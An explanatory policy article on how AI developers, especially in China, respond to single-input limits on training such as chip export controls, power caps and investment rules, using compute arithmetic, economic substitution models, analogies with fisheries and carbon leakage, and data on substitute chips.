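# How AI developers get around rules that limit only one input to training

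## What goes into a training run and what each kind of rule limits

Developers produce a large AI model through a training run, a continuous computation that usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Its inputs are chips, electricity, time and money. Governments that want to slow AI development, or keep it from a rival, mostly restrict only one of these inputs. The best-known example is the United States' export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

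INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that builds AI for finance and health, gets around such a rule by renting computation abroad. US policy kept Blackwell, then the newest generation of chips from the American designer Nvidia, out of China. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 server racks from Aivres, a US server builder, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed to the purchase, and by October 2025 the racks were being installed at a site in Jakarta. No chips entered China, INF Tech never owned any, and lawyers considered the deal legal.

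### The arithmetic of a run

How much computation a set of chips delivers depends on four quantities:

*Total computation = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × running time*

The total comes out in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's on-paper speed that a real training run achieves. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A second identity gives the power supply that the same chips need:

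*Electricity demand = number of chips × power per chip × overhead for cooling and networking*

Money buys everything on both lines, including the months of running time.

Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same on-paper speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, sets the yardstick at the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For one H100:

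*1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP*

Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, whatever precision their makers quote. For example, a chip that does half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit operations gets the same score whichever figure is used.

The table gives both units for three generations of Nvidia chip, using Epoch AI's figures, and the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data centre.

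| Chip | H100e | TPP | Site power per chip | Site power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | about 5,000 | 1.3 kW | 4.1 kW |
| H100 | 1 | about 15,800 | 2.0 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Blackwell (GB200 rack) | 2.53 | about 40,000 | 2.9 kW | 1.2 kW |

The power columns use three overheads that Epoch AI estimates for a data centre at peak operation. Other parts inside the server add 53% to the power of the AI chips themselves, switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40%. Multiplied together (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), these bring the total to 2.44 times chip power for Blackwell systems. For the two older chips, the table uses their own server power and assumes the other two overheads are the same, so those rows are approximate. But A100s clearly need more electricity than Blackwells for the same on-paper speed, about three and a half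 times as much.

H100e and TPP measure only on-paper speed, which can mislead because they ignore memory and the links between chips. For example, Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H800 as one full H100e in its chip-sales data, although Nvidia built the H800 for China with slower chip-to-chip links than the H100 has. In a run spread over thousands of chips, slower links would lower utilisation, which specification sheets don't list.

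The Jakarta racks, for example, hold 2,304 × 2.53, or roughly 5,800 H100e, which is about 92 million TPP, and they need a little under 7 megawatts at peak. A 90-day training run at 30% utilisation (an assumed but reasonable figure) would use about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A US rule of January 2025 placed special controls on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run on the Jakarta racks could reach that threshold in about eleven months at the same utilisation.

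The total computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, utilisation and running time, so a developer with half the chips can reach the same total by running them twice as long. Chip controls limit the number and speed of chips, but not their utilisation or running time. A cap on electricity limits how many chips can run at once, but it restricts training less if each chip does more work per watt.

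### Where the money goes

Hardware takes most of the money. Epoch AI's current cost model describes a US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Blackwell servers, and puts the full cost of owning and running it at $8.5 billion a year. Electricity comes to about $0.59 billion of that, or 7%. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and losses over the year. (The 40% used above is the peak figure. A grid connection has to cover the peak, while the bill follows the average.)

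Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. In the cost model, the yearly cost is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for buildings. After an adjustment for the networking gear that shares the gigawatt, computing equipment costs around $6.3 billion a year, and the building, land and electrical plant cost around $1.6 billion. Computing equipment is therefore about three-quarters of the annual cost and the site a bit under a fifth. These shares are rough because maintenance, taxes and staff also have to be included.

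If the chips last only three years, Epoch's annual total rises to about $13 billion, and electricity falls below 5% of it. If they last seven years, the total drops to $7 billion, and electricity's share rises to just over 8%.

Other estimates put electricity higher. The investment research firm Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt. That figure assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double Epoch's price, and matches a site drawing its full gigawatt all year. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives the same power bill for data centres built on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Foxconn, which builds servers, puts hardware depreciation at about six times that bill, which makes electricity about a seventh of the two combined. A fair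 range for electricity's share is therefore 7% to 14%, with the low end more plausible for a US site on ordinary industrial rates.

Even at the high end this is a small share, so a developer with less efficient chips can use a lot of extra electricity before the power bill rivals the cost of the hardware. A rule that only raises the price of electricity also does little, because doubling the price would raise the annual cost of Epoch's data centre by about 7%. An electricity rule has to withhold the supply itself to hold back a developer who can pay.

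Staff at the data centre cost little, and Bernstein treats the amount as negligible. Pay for the researchers and engineers who design the run is a real part of what a frontier model costs, but estimates of data centre costs leave it out, and a limit on chips or electricity does not restrict it.

### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which apply to an item wherever it goes. The statute behind them covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, whether by Americans or foreigners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content. BIS has extended its rules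 to some products that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment. A reseller in Malaysia with an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence to send it to Shanghai.

That is a long reach for a national law. Its most important limit is that it covers the movement of goods, and renting chips does not move them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, observe that remote access (renting computing time on chips in another country without owning or importing them) fits poorly into a framework designed for things that can be shipped. The chips in Jakarta went lawfully to an Indonesian company, and INF Tech then needed only a network connection to use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote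 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

Other gaps in the export rules concern who the buyer is and what the seller knows. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for controlled goods, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how firms have restructured to avoid it. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its Honor business to a consortium with Chinese government backing. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed technology partnerships with US firms. The rules also hold sellers to a "knowledge" standard, which limits their liability for what a customer later does with the goods. Chips already running abroad tend to stay there. When the Commerce Department tightened its position on Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026, it did not require data centres to switch off the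 chips they already had.

The controls have changed often, and not always in the same direction. The Congressional Research Service documents the steps up to August 2025:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100.
- October 2023: BIS adds TPP as a measure, which catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor.
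- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that it had restricted that spring.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for the stronger H200, alongside a 25% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service.
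- May 2026: the Commerce Department says it will enforce licence requirements for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, as Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, reported.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s' worth, to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

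### Limits on electricity and building

A limit on electricity or construction applies to a place. For example, a grid operator might decline to connect new data centres, a local authority might stop granting planning permission, or a national government might cap the industry's power use. Such a rule binds anyone who wants to build there, foreign or domestic, and covers a bank's servers as well as an AI developer's unless it includes an exception.

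A rule that limits electricity applies only in the jurisdiction that adopts it. A training run does not particularly need to be near the model's users, so a developer who cannot get power in one county or country can look for it in another. If the rule covers only grid connections, a developer may also be able to avoid it by generating power on site.

Unlike an export control, a power cap doesn't limit the quality of the chips. A site capped at 7 megawatts can run Blackwells equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, as in Jakarta, or A100s equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Each new generation of hardware therefore lets developers get more computing power without breaking the cap.

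### Limits on investment

An outbound investment rule bars a country's own residents from investing in certain foreign companies, or requires them to notify the government when they do. The US version restricts American investment in advanced chips and some kinds of AI in China. It began with an executive order by President Biden in 2023, and the implementing rule followed in 2024.

The restriction on American investment is in principle the broadest of these rules, since money pays for chips, electricity and researchers. It is also the easiest to avoid legally, because it governs only American investors. A Chinese state fund or a private lender in a third country can supply the same money without US approval. How much the rule slows a developer therefore depends on whether other investors are willing to replace the Americans, and on what terms.

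## What economics predicts when one input is limited

How much a limit on one input slows a developer depends mainly on how well other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in the price of chips relative to electricity would lead a firm to use about 20% more electricity per chip. At an elasticity of zero, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions and won't change the mix at any price.

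### A worked example

The usual formula for two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Y is output, here total computation. K is the restricted input, such as advanced chips, and E is an unrestricted one, such as electricity to run a larger number of older chips. The weight a is K's share of spending before the rule. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

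Suppose a is 0.8, which is close to computing equipment's share of a data centre's annual cost, and K, E and Y all start at 1. A rule then cuts K to 0.7.

If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5. The remaining chips contribute 0.8 × √0.7, or 0.669, so E has to contribute the other 0.331 to bring output back to 1. Solving 0.2 × √E = 0.331 gives E ≈ 2.7, so the developer can fully restore output by using about 2.7 times as much of the unrestricted input.

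If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y = 1 / (0.8/K + 0.2/E)*. With K fixed at 0.7, the first fraction stays at 0.8/0.7, while raising E shrinks the second towards zero. Output therefore cannot exceed 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, however much E the developer buys.

| Elasticity | Output before E changes | E needed to restore output | Rise in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2.7 | 11% |
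| 1 | 75% | 4.2 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 74% | no amount is enough (limit 87.5%) | – |
| 0 | 70% | no amount is enough (limit 70%) | – |

The spending column assumes that prices stay the same. Before E changes, output falls to between 70% and 76% in every row, so the elasticity is very hard to estimate from the first months after a rule takes effect. Output differs clearly between rows only after developers have had time to respond.

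The size of the cut also matters. At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer can offset a 10% cut in K by raising E to 1.8, but a 15% cut requires raising E to 3.4. No increase in E can offset a cut of 20% or more.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, applied the same function to Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022. Gas made up only about 1% of the country's spending. In their calculation, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 20% if the elasticity is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05. In March 2022 they and several co-authors had predicted that a cutoff would reduce German output by 1% to 3% in the first year, while studies financed by unions and business associations predicted a fall of 6% to 12%. Germany then cut its gas use by about 20%. Its economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank slightly that winter and stagnated afterwards. The predictions of collapse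 were clearly wrong, but this isn't a clean test, since Germany also replaced a lot of Russian gas with gas from elsewhere, and the economists were evaluating their own forecast.

The German result doesn't transfer to chips, because chips are a much larger share of the cost. With a share of 80% instead of 1%, the same 20% cut at the same elasticity of 0.05 lowers output by 19%. The same cut to electricity, which is 7% to 14% of a data centre's cost, lowers output by 9% to 12%.

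Moll and colleagues also argue that a whole economy can replace a scarce input more easily than a single plant can. A German chemical plant may need gas to make ammonia, but its customers can instead buy ammonia made with gas abroad. A developer that rents computation abroad similarly imports the results rather than the chips.

### Four yardsticks

Elasticities are hard to observe directly. Four other quantities describe a substitute path more concretely:

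- The cost premium is the extra cost of a unit of computation on the substitute path, compared with the unrestricted path. In the example with an elasticity of 2, it is 11%.
- The lag is the time between a rule taking effect and the path supplying a meaningful quantity.
- The ceiling is the most that the path can supply, whatever the developer pays. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, extra E can lift output from 74% to 87.5% and no further.
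- The leakage rate is the increase in activity outside the rule's reach divided by the reduction the rule caused inside it. If a rule removes 100,000 H100e from a country's data centres and its developers rent an extra 30,000 H100e abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 30%.

How useful a path is depends on its cost, how much it can supply, and how soon it opens. A path that adds only 10% to costs does little for a developer if it can supply only a few thousand chips or takes five years to open.

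### What a black-market price reveals

The price of smuggled chips gives a rough measure of how much a rule constrains developers, because a buyer will pay no more for an extra restricted chip than it saves them in spending on substitutes. In the production function above, a developer who has restored its output would pay up to (E/K)^(1/σ) times the legal price, where σ is the elasticity. After a 10% cut in K, this is 1.27 times the legal price if the elasticity is 2, and four times if it is 0.5.

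Smugglers deliver only if the price covers the chip, the middlemen and the risk of getting caught. Competition pushes the price towards the point where the last buyer's saving equals the last smuggler's cost. A small markup therefore means that buyers can get round the rule cheaply at the margin, either because smuggling is easy or because the substitutes are good, while a large markup means that smuggling and the substitutes are both expensive.

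The markup on smuggled chips doesn't measure how many get through. A small markup is consistent with heavy smuggling, but also with light smuggling if few people want smuggled chips because renting abroad is easier. The markup can also understate the restriction if smuggled chips come without a warranty or repairs, since buyers then pay less for them than for the same chip bought legally.

Scarcity raises prices in legal markets too. During 2021 Russia withheld almost 20% of its usual pipeline gas from Europe, and the price rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour to nearly €150 by December, according to Moll and colleagues. Buyers had few quick replacements, so a modest shortfall raised the price sharply.

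### Why substitution gets easier with time

A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but could with enough time. Economists call this pattern the Le Chatelier principle, a name Paul Samuelson borrowed from chemistry in 1947. In Samuelson's version, demand for an input responds more strongly to its price in the long run than in the short run. Milgrom and Roberts's *LeChatelier Principle* (1996) extended the result from small price changes to large ones.

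Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, proved a much more general version of the principle. They assume that a bigger adjustment never costs less than a smaller one in the same direction, and that a firm's adjustments reinforce each other. With a single input, a firm has no reason to overshoot its long-run target, because stopping at the target gives it the quantity it likes best and costs no more. They also show that the shape of the costs affects how fast a firm adjusts but not which direction it adjusts in.

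The proof fails when a developer can adjust an input only in large steps. A developer that needs a little more capacity but can only lease a whole data centre may end up with more than it wants in the long run.

For AI rules, the principle predicts that developers will first use substitutes that rely on existing equipment. A developer can run its chips for longer straight away and rent an existing data centre fairly soon, but a new power station or chip factory takes years. The early substitutes may well be more expensive than the later ones. Anyone who measures substitution a year after a rule takes effect will therefore tend to underestimate how much eventually happens.

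This prediction assumes that the rule doesn't change, but the chip controls have changed. Each revision that covers a redesigned chip, as the October 2023 revision did, makes some earlier adjustments useless and restarts part of the lag.

### Limits on fishing boats

Fisheries offer several decades of evidence on single-input limits. Governments restrict the number or size of boats to protect fish stocks and keep fishing profitable. Boyce (2004) describes considerable evidence that owners then use more of whatever the rule leaves out. In Australia's banana prawn fishery, the regulator controlled a measure of boat size and engine power from 1985 to 2001. Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton (2003), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, found that owners moved towards unregulated inputs during the 1990s, and that the fleet became less efficient as the restrictions tightened. One of the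 unregulated inputs was the length of the headrope, which runs along the top of a net's mouth.

The most detailed estimates come from salmon fishing in British Columbia, where Canada limited the number of boats from 1969 and the tonnage of each boat from 1971. Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, used a 1982 survey to estimate how owners' use of labour, fuel and gear depended on tonnage. She argued there and in *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (1991) that conventional elasticities are misleading when one input is restricted, because they are calculated as if owners could choose every input freely. Her alternative, the elasticity of intensity, is the percentage change in an unrestricted input when the restricted one rises by 1%. A negative number means the two inputs are substitutes.

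Dupont estimated that if a seine boat, which catches salmon in large nets, had to be 10% smaller, its owner would use about 4.3% more gear, 3.4% less fuel and almost the same amount of labour. For boats that combine gillnets with trolling lines, the same reduction in size would lower labour by about 4.5% and fuel by about 5.7%, and Dupont judged the limit on these boats a success. The limit worked less well on seine boats because their owners could make up for a smaller boat with more gear. Seine boats made up only 8% of the fleet but landed 38% of the fish.

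The seine estimate rests on 21 boats and is only weakly significant. Other fisheries leave more room for substitution. Dupont cites Dale Squires, who estimated an elasticity of 2.1 between capital and fuel for New England trawlers, which faced no such limits. That is about −0.75 in Dupont's measure.

Substitution also wasn't the fishery's biggest problem. In *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, Dupont (1989) estimated that the profit left after paying every input its normal return was minus 38.7 million Canadian dollars for the 1982 season. Removing about 1,000 surplus boats would have raised it to 14.1 million. Letting the remaining boats choose their own tonnage would have added another 21.4 million, and a fleet made up only of seine boats would have brought the total to 69.4 million. She concluded that substitution mattered less than the excess of boats or the poor mix of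 types. The 21.4 million gain is also uncertain, because her tests could not distinguish the ideal tonnages from the actual ones. Canada had started by issuing about 5,800 licences, with no reason to think that was the right number, and a limit that loose fails even if nobody substitutes other inputs.

*Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery* (Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart, 2011) models a fishery with a limit on capital and simulates it with data from Alaska's pollock fishery. In the model, the profits that remain under the limit depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily owners can replace capital with the inputs they can still vary.

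### Carbon leakage

Climate policy is the best place to look for leakage rates. When one country puts a price on carbon emissions, factories elsewhere may gain customers and emit more. Economists have tried to measure this leakage with models, usually before a policy starts, and with data from afterwards.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed both kinds of evidence for schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the leakage rate averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions also fell outside the scheme, for example because cleaner technology spread. The rate fell by nearly 5 percentage points for every extra 10% of world emissions a scheme covered. Small territories have high leakage rates. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open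 economy*, estimated leakage of about 70% for a carbon tax in Denmark alone.

Observed leakage is usually lower. Chen and colleagues pooled the better studies of trade in goods and found no significant effect. An OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* (2024), found some leakage and roughly estimated that trade offset 13% of the emission cuts that carbon prices caused in heavy industry. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) found no evidence that two decades of climate laws had increased leakage.

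Part of the gap arises because models estimate leakage across the whole economy, while most observational studies follow one channel, such as steel imports. The policies they study also differ. Europe gave vulnerable industries generous free permits early in its scheme, which left them little reason to move. Caron (2022) also points to evidence that trade frictions are generally strong, so customers don't switch to foreign suppliers as readily as the price gap alone would suggest.

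Models also tend to leave out the movement of capital abroad, which is the leakage channel with the clearest observed effect. Chen and colleagues found significant leakage through investment in both Europe and China, as firms opened subsidiaries outside the regulated area. In China's pilot schemes, this happened even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. The result rests on just four studies, but it makes sense, because a cost too small to make a firm abandon a working factory can still affect where it builds the next one.

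Eskander and Fankhauser found that climate laws passed in the previous three years reduced emissions from a country's production more than emissions from its consumption, which implies more carbon in its imports. Older laws had the bigger effect on consumption, and in high-income countries the long-run leakage rate may even be negative. The Le Chatelier principle might lead one to expect leakage to grow steadily as firms relocate, since substitution gets easier with time, but substitution towards what the policy was meant to encourage gets easier too.

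### What carries over to AI

The investment result probably applies best to AI. Data centres are long-lived and expensive, like factories, so an AI rule is likely to first affect where developers build or lease new capacity. The Danish estimate is also relevant, because a single county or small country that caps electricity for data centres covers very little of the world's supply.

Trade frictions do less to limit leakage under AI rules than under carbon prices. Steel has to travel by ship, but the results of a training run can be sent over an existing network. Electricity trade between US states is a closer comparison, and Chen and colleagues found that models and observations agree fairly well in that case. One model they cite estimated leakage of 45% under California's scheme.

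AI chips differ from fishing gear and cement mainly in their supply. More than 4,500 boats fished for salmon in British Columbia, and any of them could buy more gear. Almost any country can build a cement plant. But only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. A regulator therefore has few sellers to watch, and a high black-market price doesn't quickly attract new producers. Ceilings should matter much more for chips than for fishing gear or cement.

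When supply is concentrated, the amount of leakage also depends on the purpose of the rule. If factories are already producing all the chips they can, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell in China goes to a buyer somewhere else. That would be leakage of close to 100% for a rule meant to slow AI development worldwide, but if the rule is meant to keep computing power away from Chinese developers, the sale counts as leakage only if a Chinese developer rents the chip. This distinction doesn't arise in climate policy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

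Finally, the elasticity of substitution in AI training depends on which inputs are being swapped. Longer running time can fully replace missing chips, if the developer can wait. For any given model of chip, developers need chips and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, because extra power does nothing for a chip that already has enough. Older chips can replace newer ones fairly closely, but they use more electricity.

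## Replacing better chips with more chips, more electricity and longer runs

A developer who can't buy H100s can train the same model on A100s, the previous Nvidia generation, by using more of them or running them for longer. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion. The A100 draws 400 watts and the H100 700. Matching one H100 therefore takes about 3.2 A100s and about 1.8 times the power.

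### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. In that time one H100 performs:

*989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP*

The run therefore needs about 29,000 H100s. An A100 performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in the same time, so the developer would need about 93,000 of them. With only 29,000 A100s, the run would take 317 days.

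| | 29,000 H100s | 93,000 A100s | 29,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 100 days | 100 days | 317 days |
| Power of the chips alone | 20 MW | 37 MW | 12 MW |
| Purchase price of the chips | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Chip cost of this run | $72 million | $122 million | $122 million |
| Site cost of this run | $19 million | $38 million | $38 million |
| Electricity for the whole site | $12 million | $24 million | $24 million |

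The chip prices are launch prices of about $45,000 for an H100 and $24,000 for an A100, derived from Blablová and Rahman's figures for speed per dollar. The last three rows use Epoch AI's US figures for buildings and electricity, and assume that chips last five years and that the site always runs at peak load.

The extra electricity costs much less than the extra chips. The A100s draw 17 megawatts more than the H100s, which costs about $3.3 million over 100 days, or $12 million with servers, networking and cooling included. The extra chips cost $900 million to buy, and this run's share of that is $50 million. The larger building also costs more than the additional power it supplies. In total, using A100s costs about 80% more, although a developer who already owns them would pay much less.

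The runs in the two A100 columns cost the same. The slower run needs only a third of the capital, but the developer gets the model seven months later.

This arithmetic favours the A100 in several ways. It assumes 40% utilisation for every cluster, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the more chips share a run, the more data has to move between and within them each second. A cluster of 93,000 A100s would have nearly six times as many chips as the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which had around 16,000. If utilisation fell to 30%, the developer would need about 124,000 A100s, and adding them would probably lower utilisation further.

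An A100 has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory), but it is also less than a third as fast, so it has more bandwidth for each operation. Its bigger handicap is that it cannot train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which double the H100's theoretical speed. A developer who can train with them needs only about 15,000 H100s, and replacing each one then takes six A100s.

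Failures also get more frequent as the number of chips grows. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that when Meta trained its OPT model, its engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 servers running for more than a day or two at a time.

### Huawei's answer to Nvidia's racks

The supply of old Nvidia chips is limited, so China's main long-term substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. On paper, the Ascend 910C performs 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about three-quarters of the H100's speed. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance in practice. At that ratio, the example run would need about 49,000 Ascend 910Cs. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says the 60% figure is for inference (running a finished model), and training puts more demand on the links between chips.

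Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips in one system, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwells in one rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each being a third as fast as a Blackwell. The power figures below come from *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, published by Tom's Hardware.

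| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | 300 | 180 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per quadrillion operations a second | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Systems needed for the example run | 96 | 161 |
| Power for the example run | 54 MW | 23 MW |

At US prices, the additional 31 megawatts would cost about $6 million over the 100 days. Patel and colleagues estimate a slightly larger power gap and still don't consider it a limiting factor, because China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

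The chips themselves are the larger expense. Blablová and Rahman's estimates imply that the 910C costs about 2.2 times as much as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, per unit of on-paper speed, not counting the network. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, four of them with switches, and uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which send data between racks as light. Nvidia announced a comparable 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because the optical equipment made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

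Chinese local governments have paid for part of the electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had raised subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips. CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same speed, so a 50% discount would nearly equalise the two bills, but it would do little to offset the price of the chips. The subsidy probably matters more as a reward for buying Chinese chips than as relief from a serious cost.

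Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPod, takes the same approach further, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that both versions of the Ascend 950, due in 2026, have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C, according to Huawei's September 2025 roadmap. The roadmap has no chip that beats Nvidia's H200, a 2024 design, until the end of 2027. McGuire calculates that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

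### Training on weaker chips in practice

Huawei's technical papers on CloudMatrix are mostly about inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) covers running DeepSeek's trained models, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the hardware as part of a service for customers who want to use models. Neither paper includes a test of whether the system can sustain a long training run.

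The best evidence on cost comes from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes how Ant's Ling Team trained a model called Ling-Plus on five kinds of chip, which it labelled devices A to E in order of how easily it could get them. The last column below shows each chip's hourly cost divided by its on-paper speed, relative to device D.

| Device | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Cost per hour (yuan) | Cost for the same speed (D = 100) |
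|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 7 | 68 |
| B | 120 | 4.5 | 135 |
| C | 312 | 10 | 115 |
| D | 989 | 27.5 | 100 |
| E | 147 | 5.64 | 138 |

The team didn't name the devices, but Device C matches the A100 in speed, and Device D matches the H100 or H800. Device A is close to Huawei's older Ascend 910B.

Training on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about 6.35 million yuan, or around $900,000, on device D. It cost 5.08 million yuan on a lower-grade system, which is 20% less. If that system used only device A, the saving on paper would have been 32%, so its utilisation must have been about 15% lower than device D's.

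The comparison uses prices inside China, where the controls had already made premium chips scarce, so the substitute's lower cost doesn't prove that the controls failed. The true cost premium is the cost of device A relative to what an unrestricted buyer pays for an H100. The run was also small. Ling-Plus has 290 billion parameters but uses only 28.8 billion of them for each token, so training it on 9 trillion tokens took roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the example above. The 20% figure also excludes the engineers' time. The team had to cope with sudden jumps in the model's error rate and with tiny rounding differences between chips that added up to noticeably different results over a long run.

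Developers who train on Ascend chips face similar trouble on a larger scale. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is more than fifteen years old. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers often call it unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to help them move their training code to CANN.

Some Chinese developers have trained models on Chinese chips. In January 2024 the speech-recognition company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. Huawei has also trained its own models on its Ascend chips, but by mid-2025 every Ascend run it had disclosed used only several thousand chips. More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's data relied on Western hardware.

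DeepSeek had a worse experience with Huawei chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that trying to use them delayed the training of the company's next model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent planned to avoid this problem by using Huawei chips for inference (answering users' questions), which still helps with training because it frees Nvidia chips for training runs.

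### Chips designed around the limit

The October 2022 export controls covered a chip only if it combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 complied because its links were slower. According to IFP, it was on the market for nearly seven months. That was long enough for DeepSeek to obtain H800s, and it trained its V3 and R1 models largely on those and H20s.

BIS then dropped the test based on links and limited processing power directly, through TPP. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but very fast memory. The H20 is a poor training chip, and the example run would take more than 175,000 of them. In early 2025 Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. At that average price, 175,000 would cost over $2.1 billion, about the same as the 93,000 A100s.

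For inference, however, IFP found the H20 about 20% faster than the H100. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as the model generates text, so memory bandwidth often matters more than processing speed. Inference has also become part of training, since developers now use models to generate training data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that work. A chip that complied with a rule aimed at training could therefore do a growing share of training.

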